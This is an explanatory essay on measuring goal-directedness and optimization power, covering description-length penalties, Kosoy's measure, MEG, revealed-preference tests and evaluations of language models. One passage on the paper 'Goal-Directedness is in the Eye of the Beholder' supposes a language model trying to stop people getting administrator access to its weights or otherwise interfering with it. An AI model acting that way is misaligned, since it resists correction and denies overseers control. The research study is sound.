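Observers who don't know a policy's objective can search for one, but a wide enough search will find an objective that gives almost any action a high score. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky addresses this by counting the evidence an observer uses to infer that there is a mind at all, what it wants and how powerful it is. These conclusions should then make the remaining evidence easier to predict, and the gain has to exceed the evidence used to reach them. Yudkowsky calls the surplus an "epistemic profit".

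The essay gives no formula for this budget, but for tail positions, a penalty fixed in advance for each score can represent how much of the budget that score uses. A natural penalty is the number of bits needed to write the score down.

### The price of a score

Suppose the observer writes each candidate score as a string of 0s and 1s, in a code chosen before seeing any actions. The code is *prefix-free*, meaning that no string in it is the beginning of another. The description length $L(s)$ of a score $s$ is the length of its string in bits.

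A prefix-free code has room for only a few short strings. To see why, imagine tossing a fair coin endlessly and writing down the results. The sequence begins with the string for $s$ with probability $2^{-L(s)}$. It can't begin with the strings for two different scores, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. So the probabilities for all the scores add up to at most 1:

$$\sum_s 2^{-L(s)} \le 1$$

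The lengths can therefore serve as the penalties. If $b_s(a)$ is the tail position, in bits, of a reference action $a$ on the score $s$, adding up the chances for all the scores gives

$$\Pr\left[\,b_s(a) \ge L(s) + g \ \text{ for some } s\,\right] \;\le\; \sum_s 2^{-L(s)-g} \;\le\; 2^{-g}$$

The observer can therefore search every score in the code, pick the one that puts the action furthest into the tail, subtract that score's code length from the resulting bits, and treat the remaining bits as if there had been no search.

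For example, an observer with 32 candidate scores can label each with a 5-bit string. If an action gets 12 bits on the best of them, subtracting the 5 bits for the label leaves 7 bits. The probability that a reference action would do at least that well is at most 1 in 128.

The strings can also have different lengths. An observer who strongly suspects that a policy is optimizing for short patches could assign patch length the single digit 0, and each of 32 other scores a 1 followed by five more digits. After subtracting the string's length, a 12-bit result would leave 11 bits for patch length but only 6 for any other score. Choosing the lengths is like placing bets in advance, with a share of $2^{-L(s)}$ on each score.

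### One score for many situations

The observer subtracts a score's length in bits from the evidence only once, however many situations the score covers. Suppose a policy acts in 20 independent situations, and each of its actions lands in the top tenth of the reference distribution. The probability that reference actions would all do this is at most $10^{-20}$, which is about 66 bits. The table shows how many bits remain after subtracting the lengths of three different scores. A negative number means the result is no evidence against chance.

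| Situations, all in the top tenth | Bits before paying | After a 5-bit score | After a 50-bit score | After a 300-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −1.7 | −47 | −297 |
| 5 | 17 | 12 | −33 | −283 |
| 20 | 66 | 61 | 16 | −234 |
| 100 | 332 | 327 | 282 | 32 |

The observer has to set the cut-off in advance, as with the code. Someone who tries 16 cut-offs and reports the best should subtract another 4 bits. The policy can sometimes miss the top tenth and still provide strong evidence. If the observer decided beforehand to count runs with at least 15 of the 20 actions in the top tenth, a reference policy would produce such a run about once in 100 billion tries, which still gives 37 bits of evidence. These calculations assume that the reference actions are independent across situations, so twenty patches to the same file may provide little more evidence than one.

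A length penalty rules out some empty scores but only delays others. A score that lists the favored action for each situation never has a net gain, because each new situation lengthens it by about as many bits as the new action gains. The score "whatever this policy does" has a fixed length, which is at most about 112 billion bits for a network with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. If each new answer gains 200 bits, the total gain exceeds that length after 560 million answers.

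### The choice of language

The bound holds for any prefix-free code the observer chooses beforehand. But the choice of code affects which scores can still show a gain after subtracting the bits needed to describe them. "Fewest lines changed" might take five bits in a code made for comparing patches, and several hundred in a general programming language, where the program must first define a line.

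Switching between general programming languages changes every program length by at most the length of an interpreter, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, two observers can disagree completely about a single action, but about 30 more actions in the top tenth provide enough evidence to offset the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that someone could design a language to favor any conclusion applies mostly when there is little evidence, or when the observer chooses the language after seeing the behavior. Trying several languages is also a search, so picking the best of eight should add a penalty of another 3 bits.

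The limit applies to lengths but not to everything calculated from them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy discusses Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's intelligence measure, which averages a policy's performance over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. No theorem limits how much the measure can change when one universal programming language is replaced with another. The measure also assumes that the policy receives its reward as one of its observations, so an observer who doesn't know the objective can't use it.

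### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's own measure compares the length of a goal with the length of the policies that could achieve it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give a formula for it, which is easiest to read in two steps. Let $u$ be a utility function, and let $M$ be a universal computer that determines a prior over environments, with simpler environments more likely. Write $V_{u,M}(\pi)$ for the utility that $\pi$ can expect under that prior, and $K$ for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The shortest policy $\rho$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ then has length

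$$C_{u,M}(\pi) = \min\{\,K(\rho) : V_{u,M}(\rho) \ge V_{u,M}(\pi)\,\}$$

and the goal-directed intelligence of $\pi$ is

$$I(\pi) = \sup_{u,\,M}\,\big[\,C_{u,M}(\pi) - K(u,M)\,\big]$$

Subtracting $K(u,M)$ pays for the goal and the beliefs, and the supremum picks the goal and beliefs that leave the most.

Suppose a goal and a set of beliefs take 400 bits to state, and every policy that achieves the goal as well as $\pi$ takes at least 10,000. Then $\pi$ has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 9,600 bits. A utility function that rewards exactly what $\pi$ does gives a difference of about zero, because stating it takes about as many bits as stating $\pi$. This rules out the score "whatever this policy does", which a penalty on length alone only discouraged.

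The measure is close to a tail position adjusted for the complexity of the score. If someone writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a policy whose shortest program has $K$ bits appears with probability roughly $2^{-K}$. The chance that a random program does at least as well as $\pi$ is then roughly $2^{-C_{u,M}(\pi)}$. So $C_{u,M}(\pi)$ is roughly the tail position of the whole policy, in bits, with random programs as the reference distribution.

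Kosoy disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that behavior alone can't reveal a utility function. Her measure handles their sign flip. If $\pi$ is very good at $u$, it is very bad at $-u$, so even a trivially short policy does at least as well on $-u$, and $\pi$ has no score left once the goal's complexity is subtracted. This relies on an assumption about the planner, since the measure gives credit only for doing *well* on a goal. The measure also can't separate two goals that lead to the same best policy, except by preferring the one that is shorter to state. In CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, the shorter goal might well be "go right".

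Chess shows another problem. A short program can play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, although no real computer could finish running it. Even the strongest chess program then scores few bits, because this short program plays at least as well. Kosoy has also defined a version that counts computing time and memory as well as program length. It uses the logarithm of the time, so a search through $10^{40}$ possibilities adds about 133 bits, as many as writing out the answer would.

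Nobody can calculate either version for a realistic policy. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and the definition requires one search over all utility functions and another over all policies.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting what a system does. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a goal together with a procedure for pursuing it. The comparison follows Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict it.

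A falling stone is a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a huge list of weights. A thermostat is in between, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

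To make this precise, the researchers average the predictions of all devices $d$ and all goals $u$. For outputs $y$ and inputs $x$,

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_u$ is a policy that usually takes the best action for $u$ but sometimes makes a mistake. In the general theory, each weight is 2 to the minus the description length, so a long rule or an elaborate goal starts with little credit. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

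$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues use the probability of the observed behavior itself under both hypotheses, which answers the commenter who compared Yudkowsky's measure to a p-value. Their method also keeps the protection against searching over objectives. If the behavior comes from the device mixture, the ratio $M_g/M_d$ averages at most 1, so the probability that it reaches $2^g$ is at most $2^{-g}$.

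The experiment tested the method in a small grid with four balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one balloon, so specifying its goal took 2 bits. The possible devices chose each move based on the kind of square in front of them and their last move. The table gives the reported likelihoods in bits.

| What the system did | Better description | Margin in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | 28 |
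| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | 37 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 10 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 17 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | Agent | 49 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 3.6 |

(For the wall-following run, the reported posterior probability implies a margin of 25 bits, which doesn't match the reported likelihoods. Both favor a device.)

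The slow route to a balloon gave more evidence of agency than the direct one. The longer path had more moves to predict from the goal, and the balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps.

The 49-bit result for the system that changed direction depends on allowing agents to switch goals partway. When each agent had to keep one goal, the scores favored the device description by 40 bits. So an observer who considers too narrow a list of agents can be very confident in the wrong description.

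Another limit is that the method compares only devices and agents. It gives the device a probability of 92% on the random run, even though guessing uniformly among the four moves predicts that run about 4 bits better than the device mixture and 8 bits better than the agent mixture.

The choice of language causes a problem in the general theory. If the devices include all programs, one of them is an interpreter that takes a goal and pursues it. Any agent can then be described as a device by adding the length of that interpreter, so the agent description can never score better by more than this fixed amount, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by penalizing devices for computing time. But agents' planning is not penalized, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal.

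### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera wanted a measure that is easier to compute. They compare two ways of producing a policy at random. *Uniform policy sampling* (UPS) picks any policy with equal probability. *Uniform reward sampling* (URS) picks a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

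$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi = \pi_0 \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi = \pi_0 \mid \text{UPS})}$$

Their test environments had ten states with four actions in each, which allows $4^{10}$, or about a million, fixed policies. If one in 1,000 random rewards leads to a particular policy, that policy's ratio is about 1,000, or 10 bits. The ratio averages 1 over policies picked at random, so a random policy's ratio reaches $2^g$ with probability at most $2^{-g}$, as in the other bounds.

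The measure gives all rewards equal weight, which penalizes a policy with an unusual goal. If only one random reward in ten million leads to a policy, that policy's ratio is about 0.1. The policy then scores as less goal-directed than the average random policy, even if it pursues its own goal perfectly.

Xu and Rivera also define *uniform sparsity sampling* (USS) to favor simple goals. USS gives rewards to only some states or transitions and almost none to the rest. A reward that covers few states has a shorter description, so sparsity is a proxy for description length. They combine the three sampling methods in different ratios, for example USS over URS.

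Training a classifier avoids the search through the rewards that calculating the probabilities directly would require. The classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies from the two sampling methods and estimates the probability $q$ that a given policy came from URS. By Bayes' rule, $G = q/(1-q)$.

In the ten-state environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever. Random policies did this more often than policies for random rewards, which tended to pass through states with more ways out. These differences depended on the environment having enough structure. In less regular environments, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so the ratio was little help in distinguishing them from random policies.

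The classifiers failed a more demanding test in a simulated taxi game with 500 states. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to deliver passengers and randomly changed 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They call the wider results in this game inconclusive, partly because there is no agreed set of goal-directed policies to check against.

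They also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token, some on ten tokens per example and some on only one. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could recognize the sparser training when the models had learned from a different set of problems, and it placed the ten-token models between the other two kinds. The classifier detects how often a model got feedback in training, but the experiment doesn't test whether models that got feedback on fewer tokens pursue goals more strongly.

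### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a particular utility function and measure how well it predicts what a policy does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), allows for policies that pursue a goal imperfectly. For each level of expected utility, they find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this policy has the form

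$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a']}}$$

where the rationality parameter $\lambda$ says how strongly the policy favors better actions. At $\lambda = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it always takes the best action. This is also the best policy under a KL penalty if the reference distribution is uniform.

MEG is the predictive gain over random guessing at the best value of $\lambda$. For a policy $\pi$ that makes decisions $D_t$ in situations $S_t$, with $|D_t|$ options each time,

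$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\lambda\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\lambda(D_t \mid S_t) - \log \frac{1}{|D_t|}\right)\right]$$

In their main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, because the model policy then also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. On average, the log-probability it gives to the mouse's moves is

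$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Random guessing gives $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. In bits, the two values are 0.28 and 1.

A strictly increasing transformation of the utility function never changes tail position, but it can change MEG, because MEG uses the distances between utilities as well as their order. Multiplying the utility function by 2 doesn't change MEG, because half the value of $\lambda$ then gives the same policy. Multiplying by −1 doesn't change it either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69 on the utility function that rewards getting it. MacDermott and colleagues say that running away every time is just as unlikely to be an accident, and that MEG can be given a minus sign when a policy does worse than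 random to separate the two cases.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure takes the highest MEG over a whole class of them. MacDermott and colleagues limit what the utility functions can depend on, so that this search doesn't give every policy a high score. For the mouse, they might depend only on whether it gets the cheese. That leaves effectively three utility functions: one that gives getting the cheese a higher value than not getting it, one that gives it a lower value, and one that gives both the same value.

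This version doesn't penalize the search, but a penalty is easy to add. Choosing among three utility functions takes about 1.6 bits. The perfect mouse offsets this in two runs at 1 bit each, and the 80% mouse in about six, ignoring the bits needed to state how reliable the mouse is.

### Widening the goal in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. They made the task easier in steps by extending the goal from one square to four, and measured the optimal policy each time. For the unknown-utility version, they used a small neural network to define the class of utility functions.

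| Squares in the goal | MEG on the true reward | MEG on the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Widening the goal roughly halved the value for the true reward, although the value rose slightly at the last step. More policies do well when the goal is wide, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy aims for the goal. Similarly, a pass mark that many reference actions meet limits how far into the tail an action can fall.

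The unknown-utility value hardly changed, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's path better than the true reward does. The search therefore assigns the policy a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for.

Subtracting the bits needed to specify the goal wouldn't correct this mistake. With four goal squares, the narrower function predicts the policy better by 16.5 nats, or 24 bits, per run, while specifying which of the four squares count takes only 4 bits. If the gain comes entirely from dropping the farther squares, the wrong goal still scores 20 bits higher after one run, and its lead grows with each new run in the same grid. The observer could learn more by blocking the nearest squares to see whether the policy goes to the others.

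In the first row, the searched value is below the value on the true reward, which a complete search should at least match. The network's training can stop at a good utility function instead of the best one, so the method only gives a lower bound, and a low value may mean that the search failed.

Occasional mistakes also have a large effect. In another experiment, when the policy took a random action one time in ten, MEG on the environment's reward was only 2.4, while the unknown-utility value was 26.1. This is probably because of the cliff. A policy strongly directed toward the reward would almost never step toward the edge, so a few random steps there rule out a high $\lambda$.

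A score can predict a policy well because it describes a means to the goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy can affect its target only through some intermediate variable, it must look at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the target. For example, an agent that cares about next week will seem to care about tomorrow. An observer can therefore find evidence of goals without waiting for the final outcome, but a high measure of goal-directedness doesn't show that the search has found the final goal.

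MEG also describes a policy only in the situations it encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different values if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. Computing MEG also requires access to the environment, because the observer has to see how other policies would do there.

### Language models and their own text

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not tell us much, because every deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is flexible enough. If a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and always gives the same 200-token answer to a prompt, its MEG is about 3,400 bits, the same as the one-action score, whatever the answer contains.

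They avoid the problem by scoring what the actions cause, such as the squares an agent visits. They also mention penalizing complex utility functions instead. For a language model, the penalty has an advantage because some objectives are about the text itself. "Contains chocolate" is short enough that the evidence from a few recipes outweighs its penalty, while a score that names one exact answer is too long for that.

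Recent tests of language models have mostly set the model a task, which avoids the search for an objective. A low result can then mean that the model lacks either the goal or the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes measures that treat the two as the same, and defines goal-directedness by how far a model uses its abilities. By this standard, most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed. For tail position, the fair comparison is with the best action the model can find, which may be much less extreme than the best action available.

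*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the open model GPT-OSS-20B could find its way to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. The model made optimal moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. An observer who scored the model only on reaching the goal would have seen it as a goal-directed agent of limited skill.

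The researchers then put a key in some grids that had no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. In another test, two routes to the goal were equally short and one passed through a key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

The second test shows how to adjust for guessing the model's preference. If the model had no preference between the routes and the 100 runs were independent, the probability of it taking the route with the key at least 67 times would be about 1 in 2,300, or 11 bits. The researchers chose to test for keys in advance, so they don't need to subtract anything for the search. An observer who noticed the pattern afterwards, having checked 32 possible preferences, would need to subtract 5 bits, leaving 6. In both cases, the bits are evidence only against chance, and don't show whether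 the model wants keys or has learned from games that keys are usually worth collecting.

Goals stated in ordinary language are harder to encode. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a language model that might be trying to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights or otherwise interfering with it. The phrase "prevent interference" is short, but it can't be used to score actions until someone decides what counts as interference. An observer who tries ten versions can apply a 3.3-bit penalty for the choice, but this accounts only for the extra chances of a lucky result, and doesn't show that the winning version is what anyone meant by interference.

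## Testing for maximization without naming an objective

Economists can check whether someone is maximizing something without first guessing what it is. A *revealed preference test* takes a list of purchases, with the prices at the time, and checks whether any utility function could explain all of them. If utility could depend on anything, some utility function would fit any behavior, so the test lets utility depend only on how much of each good the person buys and assumes that more of each good is better. Under these limits, two purchases can be enough to rule out every utility function.

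### Two purchases that don't fit together

Suppose someone buys two goods on two occasions. Write (4, 1) for four units of the first good and one of the second.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Other bundle | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | (1, 4) | 6 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | (4, 1) | 6 |

On the first occasion, the buyer spent 9 on (4, 1) and could have bought (1, 4) for 6. With the remaining 3, the buyer could have added one more unit of each good, making (2, 5). So if the buyer maximized a utility function $U$ that rises with both goods, then $U(4,1) \ge U(2,5) > U(1,4)$. On the second occasion the prices were reversed, and the same reasoning gives $U(1,4) \ge U(5,2) > U(4,1)$. Each bundle would have to be better than the other, so no such utility function exists.

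The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. Let $p_t$ be the prices on occasion $t$ and $x_t$ the bundle bought, so that the buyer spent $p_t \cdot x_t$. If another bundle $x_s$ cost no more than that, buying $x_t$ reveals that the buyer likes it at least as much as $x_s$. These comparisons can form chains, from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and from $x_2$ to $x_3$. Write $x_t \, R \, x_s$ if a chain leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$. The purchases satisfy GARP if, for every such pair,

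$$x_t \, R \, x_s \;\Rightarrow\; p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

If the purchases reveal that $x_t$ is at least as good as $x_s$, then $x_t$ must not have been strictly cheaper when the buyer chose $x_s$.

By *Afriat's theorem*, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best the buyer could afford. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check directly. It requires a number $u_t$ for each purchase, which will be the utility of that bundle, and a positive number $\lambda_t$, which will be the value of a little more money on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases

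$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

For the two purchases in the table, the inequalities are $u_2 \le u_1 - 3\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 3\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -3(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible. When the numbers do exist, they provide a utility function:

$$U(x) = \min_t \big[\, u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \,\big]$$

The inequalities guarantee that $U(x_t) = u_t$ for every purchase. Any bundle that the buyer could afford on occasion $t$ makes the second term in the brackets zero or negative, so its utility is at most $u_t$. Each purchase therefore maximized $U$ among the bundles the buyer could afford at the time.

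One careless purchase can make a long list fail GARP, so economists also measure how badly it fails. The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) counts a comparison only if the other bundle would have cost at most a share $e$ of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which no contradiction remains. In the example, the buyer spent 9 both times and the other bundle would have cost 6, so the index is two-thirds. A list that satisfies GARP has an index of 1.

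### What the test takes for granted

Whether the two purchases contradict each other depends on more than the purchases themselves. If the shop had run out of the second good on the first occasion, the buyer couldn't have chosen (1, 4), so there is no contradiction. There is also none if the buyer's tastes changed in between, or if the buyer already had plenty of one good at home. An observer has to know what was affordable and which goods matter, and has to assume that the same preferences lie behind all the choices.

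The assumption that more is better has the most influence on the result. Without it, a utility function that gives every bundle the same value would fit any list of purchases. But the assumption also excludes some sensible goals. Suppose the buyer wants at least one unit of each good and doesn't care about having more. Both (4, 1) and (1, 4) meet this goal, so a satisficer could easily make the two purchases in the table and fail the test. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, which gave people real choices between bundles of milk and cookies, goes too far in claiming that people who violate GARP can't be maximizing any single, stable goal. A violation only rules out goals on which more milk and more cookies are always better.

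These assumptions are harder to justify for a language model than for a shopper. A code patch has no given list of goods, so an observer would have to decide that speed, readability and length are what count, that faster code is better and longer code worse, and which patches the policy could have written. These decisions settle part of the answer in advance, though they don't name an objective, because they leave open how the policy trades speed against length.

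### How often random choosers pass

A test means little if almost everyone passes. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed checking this with simulated people who pick a random point on each budget line, the set of bundles that use up the whole budget.

With the prices in the table and a budget of 9 each time, a random pick on either budget line has a one in three chance of being strictly affordable at the other line's prices. A simulated random chooser fails only if this is true of both picks, which has a probability of 1/9. Eight out of nine therefore pass, so a pass gives only 0.17 bits of information. More budgets make the test much harder. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 25, and 99.9% of its simulated choosers failed, so a pass gives about 10 bits.

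*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) builds this comparison into its test. The null hypothesis is that the consumer behaves randomly, and the data have to provide evidence for approximate maximization.

The 10 bits measure how far into the tail the whole list of 25 choices falls when the score is consistency. They don't measure how far into the tail any one purchase falls on the buyer's own objective. Ranking the purchases on a utility function that fits them wouldn't measure this either, because a function fits only if it makes every purchase the best the buyer could afford. Each purchase would come first automatically, just as an action does on a score made for it.

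Finite data also fit many utility functions. All of them rank each purchase as the best available, but they can differ in how they rank bundles the buyer never chose. Assuming the buyer is consistent, an observer can still make some predictions without knowing which function the buyer is maximizing. If the buyer picks (4, 1) on the first occasion, then choosing any bundle with more than three units of the second good on the second occasion would violate GARP. That rules out a third of the second budget line before the buyer chooses again.

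### Sen's last apple

In a 1993 article on the internal consistency of choice, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent by looking at the choices alone. He reasoned that choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other on their own. They conflict only in light of what the person is trying to do, or the values and norms they follow.

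Sen's best-known example is a guest at a dinner table with one apple left in the fruit basket. The guest would like it but politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. This behavior is reasonable, but it breaks a standard consistency condition, that someone who picks an option from a longer menu should also pick it from a shorter menu that still includes it. No utility function over "this apple", "that apple" and "nothing" can explain the guest's choices unless it gives some of these options equal utility.

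A chooser can also learn something from the menu itself. In another of Sen's examples, someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea might go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

A policy could fail in the same way. Suppose a coding policy submits the second-shortest patch because the shortest looks lazy. From the sixteen patches in the earlier example, it would submit B, which has three lines, because J has two. If J weren't available, B would be the shortest, so the policy would submit E, which has five. It would choose B from the larger menu but reject it from the smaller one, and an observer who didn't know the rule would call the policy inconsistent.

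The obvious reply is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different outcomes, and the guest ranks them consistently. This works, but the observer has to know something about manners to see that the difference might matter, so Sen's point that the judgment needs outside information still holds.

Sen's argument succeeds against a purely internal test of consistency, but not against a test that openly states its assumptions. The observer only needs to know that leaving an apple for others *might* matter, and can then check whether it does. If the guest takes the apple after hearing that there are more in the kitchen, politeness probably explains the earlier refusal. Experimenters can also design choices so that such norms are unlikely to apply, for example by having people divide points between two goods in private.

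### How finely to tell outcomes apart

Redescribing the options leads to a problem that the philosopher John Broome raised in the early 1990s. In his example, a man called Maurice has preferences that form a cycle. He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly.

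Maurice can defend himself as the dinner guest did. Staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Once we separate them, his preferences are no longer circular.

But this defense works for everyone. If every outcome includes what the person turned down, each of Maurice's three choices involves two outcomes that appear in neither of the others. Choices between pairs could then never form a circle, so requiring consistency would rule out nothing. The shopper's contradiction would also disappear if (4, 1) bought on Monday counted as a different bundle from (4, 1) bought on Tuesday.

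Broome concluded that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice is probably such a difference, though the day of the week usually isn't. He was arguing against the view, associated with David Hume, that reason can require preferences to be consistent but can't criticize them in any other way. If Broome is right, the consistency requirement has no content until someone has judged which preferences are reasonable.

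One reply is to separate two outcomes whenever the person cares about the difference. But Maurice will never have to choose between staying at home after refusing the mountains and staying at home after refusing Rome, so his choices can't show directly whether he cares. We would have to ask him or infer it from something else.

A better reply for someone testing a policy is that prediction doesn't require judging what is reasonable. The observer can fix the list of outcomes before seeing the choices, or penalize each added distinction the way a search can penalize longer scoring functions. Distinguishing cowardly choices from others is a short addition, and it predicts how Maurice will respond to other frightening trips. Defining a separate outcome for every menu is a long addition that predicts nothing. With either restriction, the test can still find regularities in behavior, but it doesn't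 answer Broome's question of whether Maurice is rational.

### Budgets for GPT-3.5

Chen and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind on a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at given prices. Each run had 25 tasks, and the researchers did 100 runs for each of four pairs of goods. They also gave the tasks to a representative sample of people in the US.

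| Goods | Runs that satisfied GARP, out of 100 | Average CCEI | People's average CCEI | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choice of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or another | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

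The model was more consistent than people in all four cases, but only with the original wording, which gave prices as the number of units one point buys. When the researchers instead gave the number of points one unit costs, the model's index fell sharply, although the available bundles were the same. A stable utility function over the goods would have given the same choices under both wordings. People's consistency also fell, but by less. For comparison, 25,000 simulated random choosers in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* averaged 0.60, though with a different set of budgets.

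Even a perfect result wouldn't show that a model was weighing the goods against each other. For example, a rule that always spends half the points on each good satisfies GARP on any set of budgets, because it happens to maximize the product of the two amounts. Chen and colleagues also checked that the model bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose, and found correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. The half-and-half rule would get exactly −1. GPT-3.5 wasn't following this rule, since its fitted preferences imply that it spent more on the cheaper good. In the terms of *Agents and Devices*, the rule is a device that looks like a perfect agent. The test can't distinguish such a device from an agent, because Afriat's theorem is about whether a utility function exists, not how the choices were made.

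Andrews proposes using such tests to evaluate current models and as a training penalty. The tests need no human labels, and a language model can answer far more budget questions than a person would tolerate. Because the theorem is an "if and only if" result, a model that satisfies GARP can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data.

Sen's and Broome's problems also arise in Andrews's proposal. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, since there is no reason its choices as a grocery shopper should match its choices as an investor. Doing so decides which choices belong to one agent. Andrews also counts it as a violation if the model answers two wordings of the same problem differently, which treats the wordings as the same outcome. Both decisions seem sensible, but Andrews doesn't derive them from the model's choices.

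Budget tasks with known goods leave out uncertainty, but most of what a policy does has uncertain results. Economists have a similar condition for bets, which holds exactly when one set of beliefs and one concave utility function explain all the bets. Andrews knows of no test of this condition on a language model. Andrews also points out that a model that passed could still have terrible beliefs and a terrible goal. A developer who trained away all the inconsistencies would therefore have a model that acts like a maximizer, but would not have learned what it maximizes.

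### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made much bolder claims about what consistent choices reveal. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had the models say which they preferred. They asked each question in both orders, then fitted utilities that vary from one answer to the next, each following its own bell curve. If outcome $x$ has average utility $m_x$ with variance $v_x$, a language model should pick $x$ over $y$ with probability

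$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The fit was better for larger models. Circular preferences among three outcomes became rarer with size and fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

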